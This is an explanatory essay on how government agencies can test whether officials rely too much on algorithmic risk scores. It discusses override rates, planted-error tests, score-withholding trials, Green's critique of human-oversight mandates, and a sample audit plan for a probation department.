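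The method is more useful to other agencies than the result. An agency that is updating its model could show scores from the old version in a random half of cases and from the new version in the rest, to see whether decisions change. Neither version would be known to be worse, but some people would get the less favorable of two scores by chance, which is harder to justify when a bad score can lead to detention. Showing a range with each score is easier, though it adds little if every score carries the same "plus or minus 2".

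### Facts the tool lacks

An agency can also tell officials what the tool leaves out. This addresses double counting and the tendency to give too much weight to whatever the score measures. Some officials do use outside information. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied college advisers who worked with an algorithm. According to Lee and colleagues, the study estimates that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions at Georgia State University plausibly drew on information the algorithm lacked.

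That finding doesn't show that a list of missing facts would prompt other officials to look for them. A list is easy to add, but officials may soon stop reading it, as judges may with the Wisconsin warning. A specific question would be harder to ignore. For example, a child welfare form could require the date someone last visited the family.

### Reasons, time and protection

Officials who have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, as IPIC's caseworkers reportedly do, have an incentive to agree with it. Asking for reasons either way would remove that incentive. The evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from experiments in which giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice reduced over-reliance. Staff would have to write something in every case, and they may paste the same sentence into each file. To limit both problems, the agency could ask for one fact from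 the file that isn't part of the score and check a sample of answers.

Officials need enough time to find reasons for their decisions. According to the EDPS, advisers in Poland's job centers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a person's profile. In Australia, staff were formally responsible for checking the welfare debts calculated by an automated system called Robodebt between 2016 and 2019. Managers had set targets for the number of debt notices, and many staff approved notices without proper review.

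Giving officials more time per case requires more staff or fewer decisions, so it is usually the most expensive remedy. A minimum review time would be cheaper, but officials can meet it by leaving one file open while they work on another. It would be better to drop output targets and check whether override rates still fall on busy days.

Officials may also need to see the reasons behind a score, but explanations can make their decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, which the EDPS also describes, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of antidepressant. An agency should therefore test explanations with both correct and wrong scores.

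None of these measures helps officials who expect trouble for disagreeing with a score. In some Polish job centers, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A rule protecting officials who depart from a score in good faith would address this directly, though the case for it rests on evidence about the problem rather than on trials of such rules. The rule could also shield an official whose overrides are careless or prejudiced, so it should cover honest disagreement with recorded reasons and leave managers free to act on a pattern of bad overrides. It won't protect officials if appraisals still reward agreement, so an auditor should compare the appraisals of staff who often override with those of staff who rarely do.

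### Publishing override rates

Publishing override rates separately for lenient and harsh recommendations, and by race, sex and age, would show patterns that are lost in a combined figure. This would address selective adherence and pressure from managers, because outsiders could see if one group rarely benefits from overrides or if one office never departs from the tool. Differences between officials can be large. The American Constitution Society found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed recommendations.

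Measuring override rates takes little effort once the agency keeps proper records, but publishing the rates can distort them. If an agency promises a 10 percent override rate, officials can reach it by overriding the score in cases that hardly matter. The agency could also adjust the tool to agree with its staff, as ICE did. It should publish overall rates without setting a target. It should give individual officials' rates to the auditor rather than the press, because officials may otherwise become more cautious to avoid blame.

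### Planted errors

An override rate doesn't show whether officials reject the right scores. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and telling the screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The EDPS suggests using this as a model to keep reviewers alert. The evidence for this method comes from airports, where a hidden weapon is easier to define than a wrong risk score.

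A benefits office could test whether caseworkers can spot wrong scores by giving them closed files, some with correct scores and others with scores deliberately set too high or too low. If caseworkers reject 60 percent of the wrong scores and 10 percent of the correct ones, they can tell them apart. If they instead reject 55 percent of the correct ones, they mostly just distrust the scores.

Planted scores must never affect a real person, so the office has to pay staff to work on cases that don't count. The test becomes a formality if the errors are too obvious or if staff learn to recognize the test files. Accidental errors are a useful alternative. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that wrongly high or low recommendations changed sentences. An auditor can look for similar mistakes in an agency's old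 records.

### Withholding some scores

Withholding the score in a random share of cases, as the Dane County trial did, is the best way to measure its influence on decisions. It may also keep officials in practice at deciding alone, though that is less certain. However, some people miss any benefit the score brings, and a law that requires officials to consider a score may not allow it to be withheld.

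The share of cases in which a trial shows scores can affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who has limited capacity to act on high-risk scores, and so responds less to each one as they become more common. It also models a judge who loses trust after seeing errors. With either judge, a trial that shows scores in half of cases could give a different result from one that shows them in nearly all. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a design in which officials start and stop using a tool on different dates, while some always have it and others never do. An agency could then check whether officials who lose the score decide as they did before they had it.

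A trial that withholds risk scores from officials would be useless if the agency withheld them only in easy cases or let officials find them on another screen.

### Announcing changes to the tool

ICE removed the release recommendation from its tool without announcing the change. Talbert argues that US agencies should disclose design features that restrict how officials can reason, and consider inviting public comment before changing them substantially. His proposal covers only tools that officials must use in decisions affecting interests such as liberty or benefits, and that also shape the record courts review. It addresses pressure from managers who change policy through software. His argument is legal, and he doesn't offer evidence that public comment changes how officials decide.

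Public comment is slow, which is a problem when an agency needs to correct an error quickly. Talbert exempts minor changes, including threshold adjustments that don't materially affect outcomes. An agency could abuse that exemption by calling every change minor. A simple safeguard is to run last year's cases through the new version of the score and publish how many recommendations change in each direction.

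### Who takes the blame

All these measures assume that a human reviewer is worth having. Ben Green, who ran the risk score experiments with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents, and compared their requirements with research on what people can do. He concludes that people can't reliably provide this oversight. They tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

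Green's second argument is that if officials can't catch a tool's errors, a rule that requires their review reassures the public without making the tool safe. An agency can then adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone. He argues that if legislators think a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The rule also gives the agency someone to blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

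Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described a similar pattern in industrial accidents. She argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs blame and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers mainly reported human error, although the operators' instruments didn't show the cooling water level directly and managers had ignored earlier problems with the filter whose blockage began the accident.

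Elish argues that the operators had less control than the public assumed, not that they made no mistakes. The same may be true of a caseworker who has three minutes to decide and a score with no explanation. But front-line workers don't always get the blame. After Spanish officers lowered a woman's risk rating and her husband killed her, the Audiencia Nacional held the Interior Ministry responsible.

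### Testing oversight before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the tool is. It would then consider how far the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Little need for judgment | Great need for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Mainly automatic | People decide, with the tool only if research shows it helps |
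| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool only if research shows it helps | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have people and the tool work together would have to show that this improves decisions. It would test the arrangement in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the tool. A public body would have to approve the agency's report before the tool went into use. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get council approval for surveillance technology. Green also wants monitoring after adoption, including checks for racial disparities in overrides.

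This would put the burden of proof on the agency, which has the data and chose the tool. It would also delay adoption, and laboratory tests have limits. A test before adoption could not have shown that Virginia judges would rely on their tool less over time. The process could become a formality if the agency commissions a favorable report and the council approves it unread. Unaided officials would also not face the same test, although Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of bail judges in one city did worse than the city's tool.

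### What a human reviewer can still offer

Defenders of human review can reply that it is meant to do more than catch statistical errors. A person can also hear an appeal and consider new facts, such as a defendant's hospital stay, without understanding the algorithm. Much of Green's evidence concerns people checking a prediction without such new information, so it is less relevant to appeals. Green also doesn't want to remove human oversight altogether.

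Recent evidence gives this reply some support. The Georgia State advisers seem to have used information the algorithm lacked, and in 2026 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges rely too much on risk tools. The admissions experiment gives weaker support because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, officers who weren't swayed by a score were not necessarily checking it.

Other evidence supports Green. The EDPS describes a 2025 study in which the European Commission's research center ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, which makes them a poor safeguard against a tool their employer chose.

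An agency should keep someone who can consider new facts and correct a decision, but it still needs to test the tool. People affected by the decision also have to know that the score exists. DHS lists no appeal process for the Hurricane Score, so the argument that people can appeal to a human offers little support for that system.

### An audit plan for an invented agency

A state probation department scores people from 1 to 10 for the risk of missing appointments. A score of 8 or more comes with a recommendation for an ankle monitor, and a lower score with a recommendation for phone check-ins. Officers make 12,000 decisions a year, 2,400 of them about people who score 8 or more.

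The auditor should request:

- the answers, score, recommendation and software version for each case, including answers that officers changed
- each officer's decision and reasons, the time spent on the file, and any change by a supervisor
- each person's age, sex and race, with names removed
- the dates of all changes to questions, weights, cut-offs and recommendations
- staff instructions, output targets, appraisal forms and disciplinary records that mention overrides

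The auditor then removes cases in which a court order dictated the outcome and makes these comparisons:

| Comparison | Result that suggests the score is binding |
|---|---|
| Override rates by direction, officer, office and group | Officers reject fewer than 5% of monitor recommendations |
| Scores shown in a random half of cases for a year and hidden in the rest | Among people scoring 8 or more, monitor use is at least 10 points higher when officers see the score, and the 95% interval excludes zero |
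| People scoring 7 and 8, before and after a change in the cut-off | Monitor use jumps at the cut-off, and the jump moves when the cut-off does |
| 200 closed files with wrong scores, mixed with 200 with correct scores | Officers reject wrong scores barely more often than correct ones |

The auditor should call monitor recommendations binding in practice only if the first two results both hold. The other two help confirm the finding. The auditor should judge check-in recommendations separately.

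If officers rarely override the tool but the trial finds no effect, their independent judgment probably matches the score. A clear effect with frequent overrides means that the score influences officers without binding them.

With about 1,200 high-scoring cases in each half, the trial can reliably detect a difference of 6 points or more. One office should keep the score in every case to check whether officers treat it differently when they see it only half the time. The 5 percent and 10 point thresholds are judgments, and another auditor could defend stricter ones. The department and the auditor should agree on the thresholds in writing before anyone sees the results.
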